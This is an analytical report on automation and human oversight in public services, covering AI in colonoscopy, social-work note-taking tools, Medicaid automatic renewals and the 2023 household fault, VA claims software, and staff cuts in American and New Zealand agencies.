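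Budzyń and colleagues also raised a doubt about earlier trials in which AI had improved detection. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, a trial that compares days with and without AI will exaggerate the benefit. A large American study largely avoids this problem by comparing different hospitals. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at 42 veterans' facilities with the tool and 97 control facilities. Detection was higher with AI whatever the doctor's skill. A German randomised trial, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, found no benefit among highly experienced doctors, so how much AI helps probably depends on who is using it and where.

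### Lost skill, missing skill and reduced attention

A tool could affect its users in three ways that people tend to call deskilling, but each needs different tests and remedies.

To test whether people have lost a skill they once had, researchers have to remove the tool and see whether performance stays low. The Norwegian team did this and found no fall. Some evidence from aviation suggests that automation erodes some skills more than others. Margondai and colleagues cite work on pilots whose manual flying skills stayed largely intact under automation, but who got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. People need those skills to supervise software, and a study that counts polyps might not detect their loss.

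New staff may never acquire the skill. All the Polish doctors were veterans, and even the inexperienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. In *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that those early in their careers often responded to every alert, while most of those late in their careers had stopped using the tool. The doctors with the most left to learn therefore relied on it most. Thirteen interviews can't show that this harmed their learning, and keeping the tool from beginners would also have a drawback, since the inexperienced Norwegians found more polyps with it. A proper test would be to train some doctors with AI and others without it, then assess how well both groups perform without it.

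People may also be less attentive while using the tool, even though their skill is intact. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. This resembles automation bias, except that the doctor may never look at what the software has missed. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that redirecting some effort is sensible, because a doctor who spends less time spotting growths can spend more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when AI is absent or wrong.

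### AI note-taking in British social work

Social workers spend about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support and much of the rest on records. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports that dozens of English councils are trying tools that record a meeting, transcribe it and summarise it in a standard template. One of these tools, Magic Notes, also suggests actions, and 85 British councils were using it by early 2025.

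Social workers mostly like these tools. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* describes an evaluation of Magic Notes in Swindon, Barnet and Camden. The product's maker commissioned it, and researchers from the Alan Turing Institute carried it out with 91 staff. In Swindon, the average time for follow-up case notes fell from four hours to one and a half, and the assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 35. Workers may have spent some of those 55 minutes writing while the other person waited, but some may have been conversation, and the figures don't separate the two.

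The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, looked more closely at mistakes. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care organisation, the institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 local authorities in England and Scotland in 2025. One social worker found that a tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had said nothing of the kind, and caught the error before it reached the file. Others were less careful, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, and a child's file ended up with wrong names or a passage about somebody's cat.

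The social worker could catch the false entry because they remembered the conversation. A manager or judge reading the file a year later would have had no reason to doubt the entry. It could also have misled later workers about the client, and possibly changed what services the client was offered.

Councils officially rely on this kind of checking. According to *Magic Notes*, Newcastle City Council's public record of how it uses the tool, practitioners must review and correct the transcript before pasting anything into the case system. In practice, some social workers spent a few minutes on this and others spent hours, writes Parker (2026), the institute's associate director, in *Scribe and prejudice?*. Swindon's workers saved two and a half hours on notes, so they could play back a whole 35-minute conversation and still save nearly two hours. But one manager wanted to find out whether the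 tools would let staff go from one home visit a day to two. If councils use the saved time that way, workers will have less of it for checking.

Careful checking would still miss some errors. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports that summaries used words such as "disabled" and "complex" significantly more often for men, and were more likely to omit or play down similar needs in women. A social worker who reads that Mrs Smith "manages with some help" may find nothing wrong, because the bias shows only when somebody compares many summaries of men and women with similar needs. Some council staff also paste case notes into ChatGPT without permission, according to people interviewed by Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) for *Fault Lines*, and the council then has no chance to check that tool.

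### Writing the record and thinking about the case

Suppose a social worker visits an older man who says he cooks every day. While writing up the visit that evening, the worker remembers that there was no food in the kitchen and arranges to go back. A recording of the visit would include the man's claim but not the empty cupboards. If the worker instead receives a fluent summary of the recording, they may approve it because it accurately reports what he said, and not connect his claim with the empty cupboards.

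Two psychiatrists, Roth and Ayers, distinguish between the patient's story, the clinician's observations and the diagnostic reasoning in psychiatric notes, which current AI tools bundle together. The distinction is also useful in social work. A tool can summarise what someone said, and the worker can check the summary against the recording, but the recording won't include most of what the worker saw or smelled. Deciding what it all means for the person's safety is the assessment itself. One practitioner in the Turing evaluation complained that the tool was "almost making professional judgements", and said they remained accountable for judging things nobody had mentioned in the conversation.

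Some social workers still do the thinking themselves when they use the tool. Another social worker in that evaluation, who has ADHD, dyslexia and arthritis, would spend about 20 minutes alone after a visit telling Magic Notes what the person had said and how the worker interpreted it. The tool then organised this into an assessment, which the worker corrected. The worker reasoned aloud and left only the writing, which used to take days, to the tool. Before the tool, some social workers wrote their notes in the early hours of the morning, and Parker accepts that AI-assisted records may be as good as or better than those an overstretched worker writes unaided.

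The British evaluations mostly cover time saved, satisfaction and errors that staff happened to notice, so they can't show whether judgement has suffered. A council could find out more by showing recorded visits to two groups of social workers, having one group write its own assessments and the other correct AI drafts, and then asking both what risks they had seen. The result would matter most for newly qualified staff. Many of the people praising these tools learned to assess a case by writing assessments, so they know what a summary ought to contain. If AI does weaken judgement in social work, it will probably be mainly because new workers never acquire certain skills, and studies of current staff would take years to detect this.

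### Whether lost skill matters if AI is better

Most people have stopped doing long division by hand and are no worse off. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. If AI does a task better than people, perhaps we need not worry about whether people can still do it unaided either.

Medical diagnosis best supports this objection. In a 2025 Microsoft study that Margondai and colleagues discuss, an AI system correctly diagnosed between 80% and 85.5% of 304 cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists working on unusually difficult cases without search engines or colleagues, and they would probably have done better with their normal resources. Even so, a moderate loss of diagnostic skill would matter little to a patient who could rely on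 a system so much more accurate.

The system still got roughly 15% to 20% of these cases wrong, and somebody has to find such errors. A physician who gets 20% of the cases right working alone is poorly placed to find them, even with every skill intact. Where AI is this much more accurate than doctors, preserving doctors' skills would not be much of a safeguard.

Comparing a system's output with what later happened to patients is more promising. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested it on patients' records, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not revealed this weakness. The same kind of check can also show that AI is working. In a Swedish breast screening trial of almost 106,000 women, researchers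 counted the cancers that surfaced between screening rounds and found no more with AI than without it.

In social work, later events rarely show whether an assessment was good. A child who stays at home and comes to no harm may have been safe or may have been lucky, and an older woman who gets too little help may cope badly for years. To judge an assessment, a council usually has to ask an experienced social worker to look at the case. Lost skill therefore matters more in social work than in diagnosis, even if AI became equally good at both, because human judgement is the standard for testing social work software.

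In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and expect the problem to get worse. Their position paper extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. Its claims are stronger than the evidence supports. The paper relies partly on research on brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, and Margondai and colleagues treat one such study, with 54 participants, as suggestive at most. But some of the precautions the paper recommends, such as rotating overseers and practising the underlying skill, are easy enough to be worth taking before better evidence is available.

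Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. A council could similarly have social workers write one in ten sets of case notes themselves. At Swindon's speeds, ten sets would then take 17.5 hours, compared with 15 if the tool were used for all of them and 40 before it arrived, so the council would keep 90% of the time it had saved. A senior social worker who can tell a good assessment from a poor one could then compare the two kinds of notes. In twenty years, the people making that comparison will have to come from those who are newly qualified today.

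## Automatic Medicaid renewals: when less human handling helps

Renewing someone's Medicaid coverage usually takes much less judgement than assessing a child or examining a bowel. The official mainly needs to know what the household earns, and the government often has that information already. Many Americans have lost coverage because a state sent them a form and didn't get it back. Software that makes the form unnecessary has helped others stay covered.

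Medicaid is the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, including children, pregnant women, and elderly and disabled people. Each state runs its own programme and shares the cost with the federal government. A related programme, CHIP, covers children in families that earn slightly too much for Medicaid, and most of the figures here include it. Incomes and households change, so states normally check once a year whether each person still qualifies.

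### How an automatic renewal works

Before asking a person for anything, the state must try to renew their cover using information it can already get. Officials call this an ex parte renewal. The steps appear in CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter to the states from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid:

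1. The state's software looks up the person's income and other details in its own files and in outside sources, such as employers' wage reports and food assistance records.
2. If the information shows that the person still qualifies, the state renews their cover and sends a notice. The person doesn't have to sign or return anything if the details are right.
3. If the information is insufficient, the state sends a form that asks only for what is missing. Most people have at least 30 days to return it.
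4. If the form does not come back, the state gives at least 10 days' notice and ends the person's cover. The person then has 90 days to return the form without having to apply again.

Kropp, Mann and colleagues (2024) report in *Unveiling the Human Experience of Medicaid Renewals* that the form is long in most states, sometimes more than a dozen pages. They worked on renewals at the US Digital Service, a team of technologists in the federal government.

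When a match fails, the state asks the person for information. It ends their cover only if the answer shows that they no longer qualify, or if no answer arrives.

### After the pandemic protections ended

During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they removed almost nobody from Medicaid. Enrolment rose from 71 million to 94 million. The condition ended on 31 March 2023, and states had to recheck everyone's eligibility with fewer staff, software that had sat unused for three years and many out-of-date addresses.

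By mid-2024 more than 25 million people had lost their Medicaid cover and more than 56 million had renewed it, according to *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes* (Tolbert and Corallo, 2024). About 69% of the losses, or 17 million, were procedural, meaning that the state had not received the paperwork it wanted, rather than that it had found the person ineligible. Software carried out 61% of the renewals, or about 34 million.

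Some of the 17 million will have ignored the form because they knew they no longer qualified. *Health Characteristics of Adults Unable to Complete Medicaid Renewal* points out that the states never determined whether the 17 million were still eligible, so nobody knows how many were. In Alabama, about a quarter of the people removed had enrolled again within 90 days, officials told legislators (Fortune, 2024). Most of those people had probably been eligible all along.

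Counting terminations exaggerates how many people lost cover for good. Total enrolment fell by about 13 million, roughly half the number of terminations, because some people returned and others joined for the first time. Even a two-month gap in cover, though, is serious for someone who needs insulin. *US Coverage Changes During Medicaid Unwinding in 2023* (McIntyre, Morein and colleagues, 2025) notes that some of those who left moved to other insurance, but it also cites a four-state survey in which nearly half of the low-income adults leaving Medicaid became uninsured.

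### Whether automation kept people insured

States differed widely in how much they automated. Software handled at least 90% of renewals in Arizona, North Carolina and Rhode Island, but 11% or less in Pennsylvania and Texas. These differences only partly matched how many people each state removed, so they are not strong evidence for automation. Texas was one of five states that removed more than half of the people they reviewed, and North Carolina was one of five that removed fewer than a fifth. Pennsylvania was not in the first group, and neither Arizona nor Rhode Island was in the second.

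The comparison is also unfair in several ways. North Carolina raised its income limits for adults in December 2023, so more of the people it reviewed would have qualified. CLASP, an anti-poverty organisation, notes in *What We Do and Don't Know from the Medicaid Unwinding Data* that some states began with people they already suspected were ineligible. It also warns that a state with many automatic renewals may have a high share of procedural losses. Presumably the software has already dealt with the easy cases, so the forms go mostly to people whose records don't show that they qualify. An older study, *Duration and Continuity of Medicaid Enrollment Before the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that automatic reviews were associated with fewer people dropping out and coming back, but also with shorter cover on average.

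Better evidence comes from states that changed their software partway through. Between March 2023 and April 2024, the US Digital Service sent a small team to eight states to find out why their software was failing to renew people's coverage. Pamela Herd, Donald Moynihan and colleagues compared four of these states (California, New York, South Carolina and Wisconsin) with states the team had not helped. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Automatic Medicaid renewals increase coverage, reduce procedural denials, and administrative burden* (2025) summarises the results. Luke Farrell, who worked on the team and co-wrote the study, gives more detail in *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements*.

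| Outcome | Change relative to other states |
|---|---|
| Automatic renewals | up 21.6 percentage points |
| All renewals | up 7.7 points |
| Procedural denials | down 8.3 points |

For every 100 people due for renewal, software renewed about 22 more than before, but only about 8 more people kept their cover. The other 14, roughly two-thirds of those affected, would apparently have managed to return the form, so automation only saved them some paperwork. Procedural denials fell by almost as much as renewals rose, which suggests that most of the people who had been losing cover over paperwork did qualify, at least according to the data the state was using.

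These estimates are much more convincing than the comparison of Texas with North Carolina, but they have weaknesses. The team chose states that needed help and could accept it, so the same visit might achieve less elsewhere. It also rewrote notices and redesigned envelopes, which may have produced some of the gain. Farrell was evaluating his own work, though the sudden improvement is hard to attribute to anything else. Hawaii, which the study didn't cover, changed its software in two weeks, and an official said the automatic rate had risen by 15% the next month.

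The team found many of the problems by reading the rules as programmers had coded them. One system multiplied quarterly income by 12 to get annual income. A cleaner who earned $4,000 a quarter would have appeared to earn $48,000 a year instead of $16,000, and would have had to prove otherwise. Farrell says many states had built up years of such mistakes and never had the capacity to review them. Private contractors build and run most of these systems, and state staff often struggled to get errors fixed even after finding them. This is good evidence that automation can leave an agency without the skills to understand its own decisions. The remedy was to bring in people who could read the code, and their work led to more automation.

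### The household fault of 2023

In the most serious known error in automatic renewal, some states' software tested each household as a unit. Federal rules require states to test each person separately, because Medicaid's income limits are higher for children than for adults, so a child often qualifies when a parent doesn't.

CMS illustrated the rule with an imaginary mother and son, Maria, aged 35, and John, aged 4. Their household income is 200% of the federal poverty line. Their state's limit is 133% for adults and 210% for children, so John qualifies and the state must renew his cover at once. Maria appears to earn too much, so the state sends her a form. If she doesn't return it, she loses her cover but John keeps his. A state using the faulty software would have sent a form for both of them and ended cover for both if it wasn't returned, even though the state already had information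 showing that John was eligible.

On 30 August 2023, CMS ordered every state to check its software. By 21 September, 29 states and Washington, D.C. had acknowledged the fault, according to HFMA (2023), an association of healthcare finance managers. The states estimated that they had wrongly removed nearly 500,000 people, many of them children. They had to restore cover from the day it ended. Maryland restored cover for 5,153 children who may have lost it between May and July, Maryland Matters (2023) reported.

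It is less clear who discovered the fault. In the letter, CMS wrote only that it "has learned" of the problem. NAMD, the association of state Medicaid directors, said that CMS had identified it about two weeks before and that it had "not emerged previously". Farrell lists denying children because of their parents among the errors that came up when the Digital Service reviewed states' rules, and the U.S. Digital Service claims credit for supporting CMS's action in *Cutting red tape for Americans renewing their health coverage*. Federal staff most likely found the fault while examining how state systems worked, rather than through families' complaints. A mother in Maria's position would have known that she hadn't returned the form, so she would have had little reason to suspect the software.

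By the definition used here, about 30 governments had over-automated, since none of them had noticed that their systems were breaking a basic rule. Within about five weeks of the fault being noticed, the states had agreed to restore cover to half a million people. Repairing the software took longer, and CMS expected some states to need several months. Until its software was fixed, a state could keep processing families' renewals if its staff checked every household that had not returned a form and renewed the eligible members by hand. A state that couldn't tell which family members the fault had affected had to reinstate the whole household.

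Half a million is about 3% of the 17 million procedural losses over the whole period. The share was higher in the summer of 2023, when states had completed far fewer reviews. But most people who lost cover over paperwork lost it because they did not return a form their state was entitled to send.

### Errors that grant and errors that withdraw

When software wrongly renews someone's Medicaid, taxpayers pay for insurance they no longer qualify for. The person has little reason to report the mistake and may not know about it. In early 2023, states' records showed 54.6% of American children enrolled in Medicaid, but families reported cover for only 36.2%. McIntyre and colleagues think confusion explains part of this gap. Wrongful renewals can therefore continue until an auditor compares the state's records with better information.

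A wrong termination harms the patient. Farrell's team met families who found out they had no insurance when they went to the doctor or tried to collect a prescription. They had every reason to complain, but to get the error corrected they had to work out that the state had made one, reach an overstretched call centre and supply documents. As with Robodebt, the burden of proof fell on the person even though the government had more information and staff.

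This asymmetry is a good reason to let software grant benefits more freely than it withdraws them, but wrong grants still do harm. Money that a state spends on people who no longer qualify is unavailable for those who do, and Tolbert and Corallo acknowledge that keeping everyone enrolled during the pandemic raised spending and covered some ineligible people. An agency can also later demand the money back from the recipient. States could limit this harm by checking a random sample of automatic renewals against recent payslips, which would burden a few thousand people instead of millions.

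If the state's records show that someone still qualifies, it renews their cover without needing a reply. Otherwise it sends a form, and people who don't return it lose their cover, whether they now earn too much to qualify, have moved house or are in hospital. The household fault was so damaging because it put children who needed no form into the group who would lose their insurance if nobody replied.

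Financial penalties can strengthen either kind of caution. In 2023, CMS threatened to withhold federal money from states that kept dropping eligible people, which gave those states a reason to look for errors that nobody had reported. States now face new penalties for improper payments. *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials said these penalties might make them more cautious about which data they accept. If a state rejects more matches to avoid paying for ineligible people, it will send out more forms. Some eligible people will fail to return them and lose coverage, which would not count as an improper payment.

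### Work requirements and six-monthly renewals

In July 2025, President Trump signed a law that makes renewal harder and more frequent for many adults. It applies in 43 states and Washington, D.C., and mainly affects people who qualify because their state expanded Medicaid to more low-income adults. About 20 million people qualified this way in 2025. From 1 January 2027, those aged 19 to 64 will have to work, volunteer or do job training for 80 hours a month, study at least half-time, or earn above a set amount, unless they have an exemption such as serious illness. States will check their eligibility every six months instead of every year.

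Doubling the number of renewals could greatly increase the losses. Public Health Post's *Medicaid Renewal and the Risks of Unenrollment* describes a study in which 13% of people lost cover at their annual deadline, and more than half of them still had no Medicaid a year later. If 13% of those still enrolled lost cover at each six-monthly deadline, 24% would have lost it after two deadlines. This overstates the wrongful losses, because some people would no longer qualify, but it doesn't account for the extra difficulty of proving one's hours. Kropp and colleagues quote Moynihan on an earlier work requirement in Arkansas, where most people who lost cover were working or should have been exempt, and had struggled mainly with the reporting.

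States hope that software will do much of the verification. In discussions with Tolbert and colleagues, officials from eight states estimated that data matching could confirm that 60% to 80% of current enrollees subject to the rule were complying or exempt. If those rates held for all 20 million, 4 to 8 million people would have to supply evidence themselves. Payroll records cover people with steady jobs well, but states have little information about gig workers or people who are homeless. As in Australia, automation works worst for people with irregular work. States can also use medical claims to identify people too ill to work, but new applicants have no claims yet.

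Six states (Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma) told Tolbert and colleagues that they plan to use AI for the new rules, and 21 were undecided. Five of the six want it to process documents and improve data matching. Two will have it search medical claims for diagnoses that could exempt someone, and three will have it deal directly with the public. These uses carry different risks. If AI overlooks a diagnosis in the claims, the state can still ask the patient for proof. If it misreads a payslip sent in as proof, the patient may lose their insurance unless a member of staff looks at the document.

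The automation itself needs people to set it up and revise it. In the same survey, 22 states said a lack of staff made it harder to connect new data sources, although those connections would reduce caseworkers' workload. Many states had started reprogramming before they knew the federal rules, and *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026) reports that the rules upended months of this work when they arrived in June 2026. States can no longer call on the Digital Service team that helped them in 2023, because the administration has replaced that organisation.

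Food assistance, which the 2025 law also tightened, gives some idea of what could go wrong. ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports that national participation fell by 14% between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than official forecasts. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials attributed to their own difficulty implementing the rules.

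On 13 November 2026, CMS offered states a grace period until 30 June 2027. States that accept will check whether people meet the work requirement, but will not deny or end anyone's coverage solely for failing it. CMS also urged all states to automate as much of the checking as they can and to test how their systems handle missing or conflicting data. States have until 11 December to decide whether to accept the grace period. By late November about a dozen had said they would, while Iowa had declined and was due to start on 1 December. Nebraska has enforced the requirement since May. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the changes.

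A state that accepts the grace period will be able to run the new system on real cases before it can take away anyone's coverage, a chance Australia's home care programme didn't have. Each month, the software will produce a list of people it would have removed, and staff could telephone a random sample to find out how many were working, studying or too ill to work. People who don't answer would need a second attempt or a visit, since they may be the same people who don't return forms.

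## Fewer staff and more AI in American and New Zealand agencies

The US Digital Service fixed Medicaid renewals by sending skilled people to states that lacked them. Other agencies have cut staff while adding AI, expecting software to do much of the work of those who left. That leaves fewer people to catch mistakes. Oversight could still improve if the software makes fewer mistakes than people did, or if it saves the remaining staff enough time to check more carefully.

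### Veterans' disability claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) compensates people for illnesses and injuries that result from military service. It paid more than $195 billion to over 6.9 million veterans and relatives in the 2025 financial year, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026). Sterling Thomas is chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

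To decide a claim, an examiner has to find out where and when the person served, what is wrong with them, and whether the law links the two. A machine-learning tool called Automated Decision Support does some of this searching. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports that Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, gave Congress the example of Navy veterans. The tool checks whether they served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas, where the law presumes that service caused some illnesses. It then shows the examiner which requirements the claim meets. Other VA software searches evidence folders and fills in memos about toxic exposure, according to U.S. Medicine.

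At a House hearing on 13 July 2026, Robert Orifici, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, said that a trained employee decides every disability claim and that the tools "do not replace" human decisions. Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, replied that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. According to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*, she said the tools often produced incorrect information, which slowed examiners down and left them feeling like an "unpaid software tester". *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that VA employees also said a VA automation tool's mistakes can delay benefits or lead to wrong denials.

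If the examiners are right, they are correcting the software's mistakes while managers still expect them to finish a set number of claims. These complaints can't show how common the mistakes are, since examiners have more reason to mention bad results than good ones.

VA's own figures look better. Devlin said the average claim took 81 days, down from 141 in January 2025, and that accuracy was above 94%, the highest in two years. Tim Kennedy, a Democratic congressman, pointed out that only 83.31% of claims were entirely correct. Both figures can be true, because a claim may cover several conditions and one mistake makes the whole claim wrong. If VA decides each condition correctly 94% of the time, a claim with three conditions has about an 83% chance of being entirely correct (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94).

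The rise in accuracy is the best evidence that VA can manage with fewer examiners. But 94% is still below the department's target of 98%, which it has missed for more than a decade, according to The War Horse, a military news site, so poor decisions are not a new problem. Barrett (2026) reports in *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment* that a watchdog found 17,900 disability cases with at least one error from June 2024 to May 2025. More than half of that period came before the staff losses Budzinski described.

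Katz (2026) reports in *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* that the number of veterans waiting for a review of their claims has doubled since President Trump took office. One veteran received a denial letter that mentioned medical problems he didn't have, and he thought somebody had pasted in text from another person's case. The longer queue is only weak evidence of worse decisions. The VA has been deciding claims at a record rate, which would lead to more requests for review anyway, and the queue also grows when reviewers are slow.

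An earlier tool provides better evidence of how examiners respond to faulty information. From December 2021, it collected blood pressure readings from medical records and summarised them for the examiner. *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), by the department's inspector general, found faults in 37% of one batch of 30 summaries and 57% of another, or about 28 in all. Faulty summaries led to wrong decisions on more than a quarter of the 60 claims, so more than half of the faulty summaries got past a trained examiner. The samples were small, and VA now updates Automated Decision Support every six to eight weeks, so today's tool may be much better. But Orifici's assurance that a person makes the decision would also have been true of those 60 claims, including the ones decided wrongly.

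### Survivors' claims that software grants alone

Orifici was speaking only about disability claims. When a veteran dies because of their service, VA pays monthly benefits to surviving relatives, and software grants some claims for these benefits with no official involved. It reads documents such as the death certificate, applies rules that VA staff wrote, authorises the payment and writes the letter. It never refuses a claim, because any that it can't grant go to staff.

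VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of about 8,100 automated grants from September 2023 to August 2024. The evidence supported most of them. At least 2% led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million in total, in some cases because the software had linked a death to military service without medical evidence. In almost all cases, the decision or letter broke a legal or procedural rule, most commonly by failing to list the evidence or to tell survivors which facts VA had accepted in their favour. Those favourable findings generally bind officials who review the case later, so survivors who don't know about them may have to argue for something VA has already accepted.

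An analyst had reported the missing evidence in April 2020, the month before VA began using the system. VA closed the report that month without changing anything, and inspectors found similar faults in decisions from autumn 2025. VA's checklist for reviewing automated decisions didn't cover most of these requirements, although its checklist for staff decisions did. VA also didn't tell Congress in its modernisation plan that software granted some claims on its own, even though a 2022 law required the plan to address the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end".

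These faults are much less serious than Robodebt's, since most of the survivors were entitled to the money. The inspectors also did not measure how often staff made the same mistakes, and VA officials said staff often skipped the full explanation that the rules then required. Scott Hope of Disabled American Veterans told Task & Purpose that he still supported automating claims that depend on clear rules, provided human oversight was strong enough to spot errors. VA agreed to revise its checklist but only partly accepted the recommendation to strengthen the automation.

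### How long a reviewer has

Staff cuts quickly reduce the time available for checking decisions. Suppose an agency makes one million decisions a year, an officer must review each one, and each officer has 1,500 hours a year for this work.

| Officers | Total hours | Time per decision | Decisions they could check for 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | 250,500 | 15 minutes | All of them |
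| 50 | 75,000 | 4.5 minutes | 300,000 |

With 50 officers, the agency can still truthfully announce that a human reviews every decision.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) describes a Philadelphia official who made the final check on disability claims. Over three years the official approved about 85,300 claims, averaging 4.7 minutes each, compared with 21.1 minutes for others in the same job nationally. Inspectors took a random sample of 32 approvals from the first half of 2024 and found errors in 27. They estimated that about 84% of the official's approvals in those six months contained at least one error. The official had approved about 300 decisions without opening any documents.

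This case did not involve AI, and some of the errors were procedural and did not affect anyone's benefits. The inspectors didn't test approvals by officials who took 21 minutes, so it is unclear how much of the error rate came from haste. It is more worrying that oversight revealed so little. The official passed the routine quality checks, which covered less than 1% of the approvals. A senior manager elsewhere in VA had called the pace "a red flag", but local managers had a strong incentive not to intervene, because in one year the official supplied more than half of the claims the office needed to meet its target.

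A defender of the smaller staff could argue that software lets an officer do more in 4.5 minutes. If an officer used to spend 12 of the 15 minutes looking for documents and three thinking about them, an officer who receives them all in order could now think for longer. This argument is good when the software finds everything, but an officer who wants to check whether it missed something has to repeat at least part of the search, and 4.5 minutes is probably not enough for that.

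The 50 officers would do better not to review every decision. If a quarter of decisions, or 250,000, went against the applicant, the officers could spend 15 minutes on each and use the remaining 12,500 hours to check a random sample of 50,000 approvals. Some wrong approvals would get through, but the agency could estimate how many from the sample.

### Social Security's telephone line

The Social Security Administration, which pays American retirement and disability benefits, has reported large improvements alongside heavy use of automation. The average wait on its national telephone line fell from 28 minutes in the 2024 financial year to 5.6 minutes in 2026, according to its *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). Call routing and a voice-recognition system handled 40% of calls. The agency also cut its backlog of new disability claims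 from nearly 1.2 million to 911,000.

ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) reports that the commissioner, Frank Bisignano, had already said in June, following complaints about staff cuts and long waits, that service was getting much better. The complaints and the improvement could both be real, because average service can improve even when people whose problems the software can't handle are served badly.

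The 5.6-minute average is hard to interpret partly because it is unclear which calls it includes. If the agency counted the 40% handled by software as answered immediately, the other callers would have waited an average of 9.3 minutes, still a third of the old wait. If it counted only callers who reached a person, they would have waited an average of 5.6 minutes.

A short wait also doesn't show that callers got what they needed. They may hang up because the voice system has answered their question or because it keeps misinterpreting what they say. The agency could tell the two apart by counting how many people ring again within a week and phoning a random sample of those who don't. Wrong answers matter more here than in most call centres, since a widow who is wrongly told she doesn't qualify may never apply, leaving no decision to review.

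### The Agriculture Department official's objection

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference on 21 October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". He said the department no longer had the staff or contract support for it (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He was talking about AI agents in IT and security work, not about decisions on farm payments or food assistance.

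Rojas would give each agent a minimal role and minimal access to the department's systems. Before letting an agent run without a person, he would require a good framework for managing risk, an analysis of the networks, and a buffer zone between internal systems and the outside. The department would then monitor the networks and tools continuously. An official from the border agency at the same conference still favoured keeping humans in the loop.

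In network security, Rojas's position is reasonable. Software can receive far more alerts than a person could read, and an agent without access to a database can't delete it. His safeguards would protect benefit claimants much less. An agent with permission only to approve or refuse applications could refuse thousands of eligible people without exceeding its access, and network monitoring would detect nothing unusual. An agency that applied his argument to benefit decisions would need a different kind of monitoring, such as having experienced officers decide a sample of cases again.

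### New Zealand's plan to remove 8,700 jobs

In May 2026 New Zealand's finance minister, Nicola Willis, announced that the core public service would lose about 8,700 jobs by 2029, with AI and other technology taking over part of the work. Sinclair (2026), in *Is the NZ government sleepwalking into its own automation scandal?*, rounds the number to 8,500 and gives the claimed saving as NZ$2.4 billion over four years. Cabinet papers suggest that the total may have to exceed 11,000 to meet the government's cap of 55,000 full-time posts, according to Tilo (2026), in *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts*.

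The government had reasons beyond cost. The workforce had grown to 64,500, and the head of the public service, Brian Roche, wanted to merge 42 agencies into 15 to 20 with shared technology. He called for a "much [more] aggressive/targeted approach to AI" and treated the cap as a way to make agencies use it. For *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026), the national broadcaster RNZ reviewed 16 official documents on the plan. Officials had warned that a cap of 55,000 could increase the risks to performance, and advised allowing until 2031 to reach it. Roche backed 2029 but told ministers they would have to tolerate more risk.

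RNZ found little detailed modelling of the savings or of what more AI would cost. That is a more serious weakness than the lack of a foreign precedent, which the main public service union, the PSA, emphasises, because some country has to go first and AI has improved quickly enough that past results are a poor guide. The cap equals 1% of New Zealand's population, which is not an estimate of how much work AI can do. If agencies cut jobs before trying the software and it works poorly, the people who knew how to do the work may already have left. Agencies could instead try the software first and then cut the jobs they turned out not to need.

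Willis's NZ$2.4 billion is about NZ$276,000 per job over the four years. Software licences, new data systems and the staff to run them could take a large part of that. Sinclair adds that a small country has little bargaining power with foreign AI companies, and that leaving a supplier becomes expensive once public services depend on it. She also worries that officials will lose the ability to make difficult judgements, and points out that New Zealand has no law specifically on AI.

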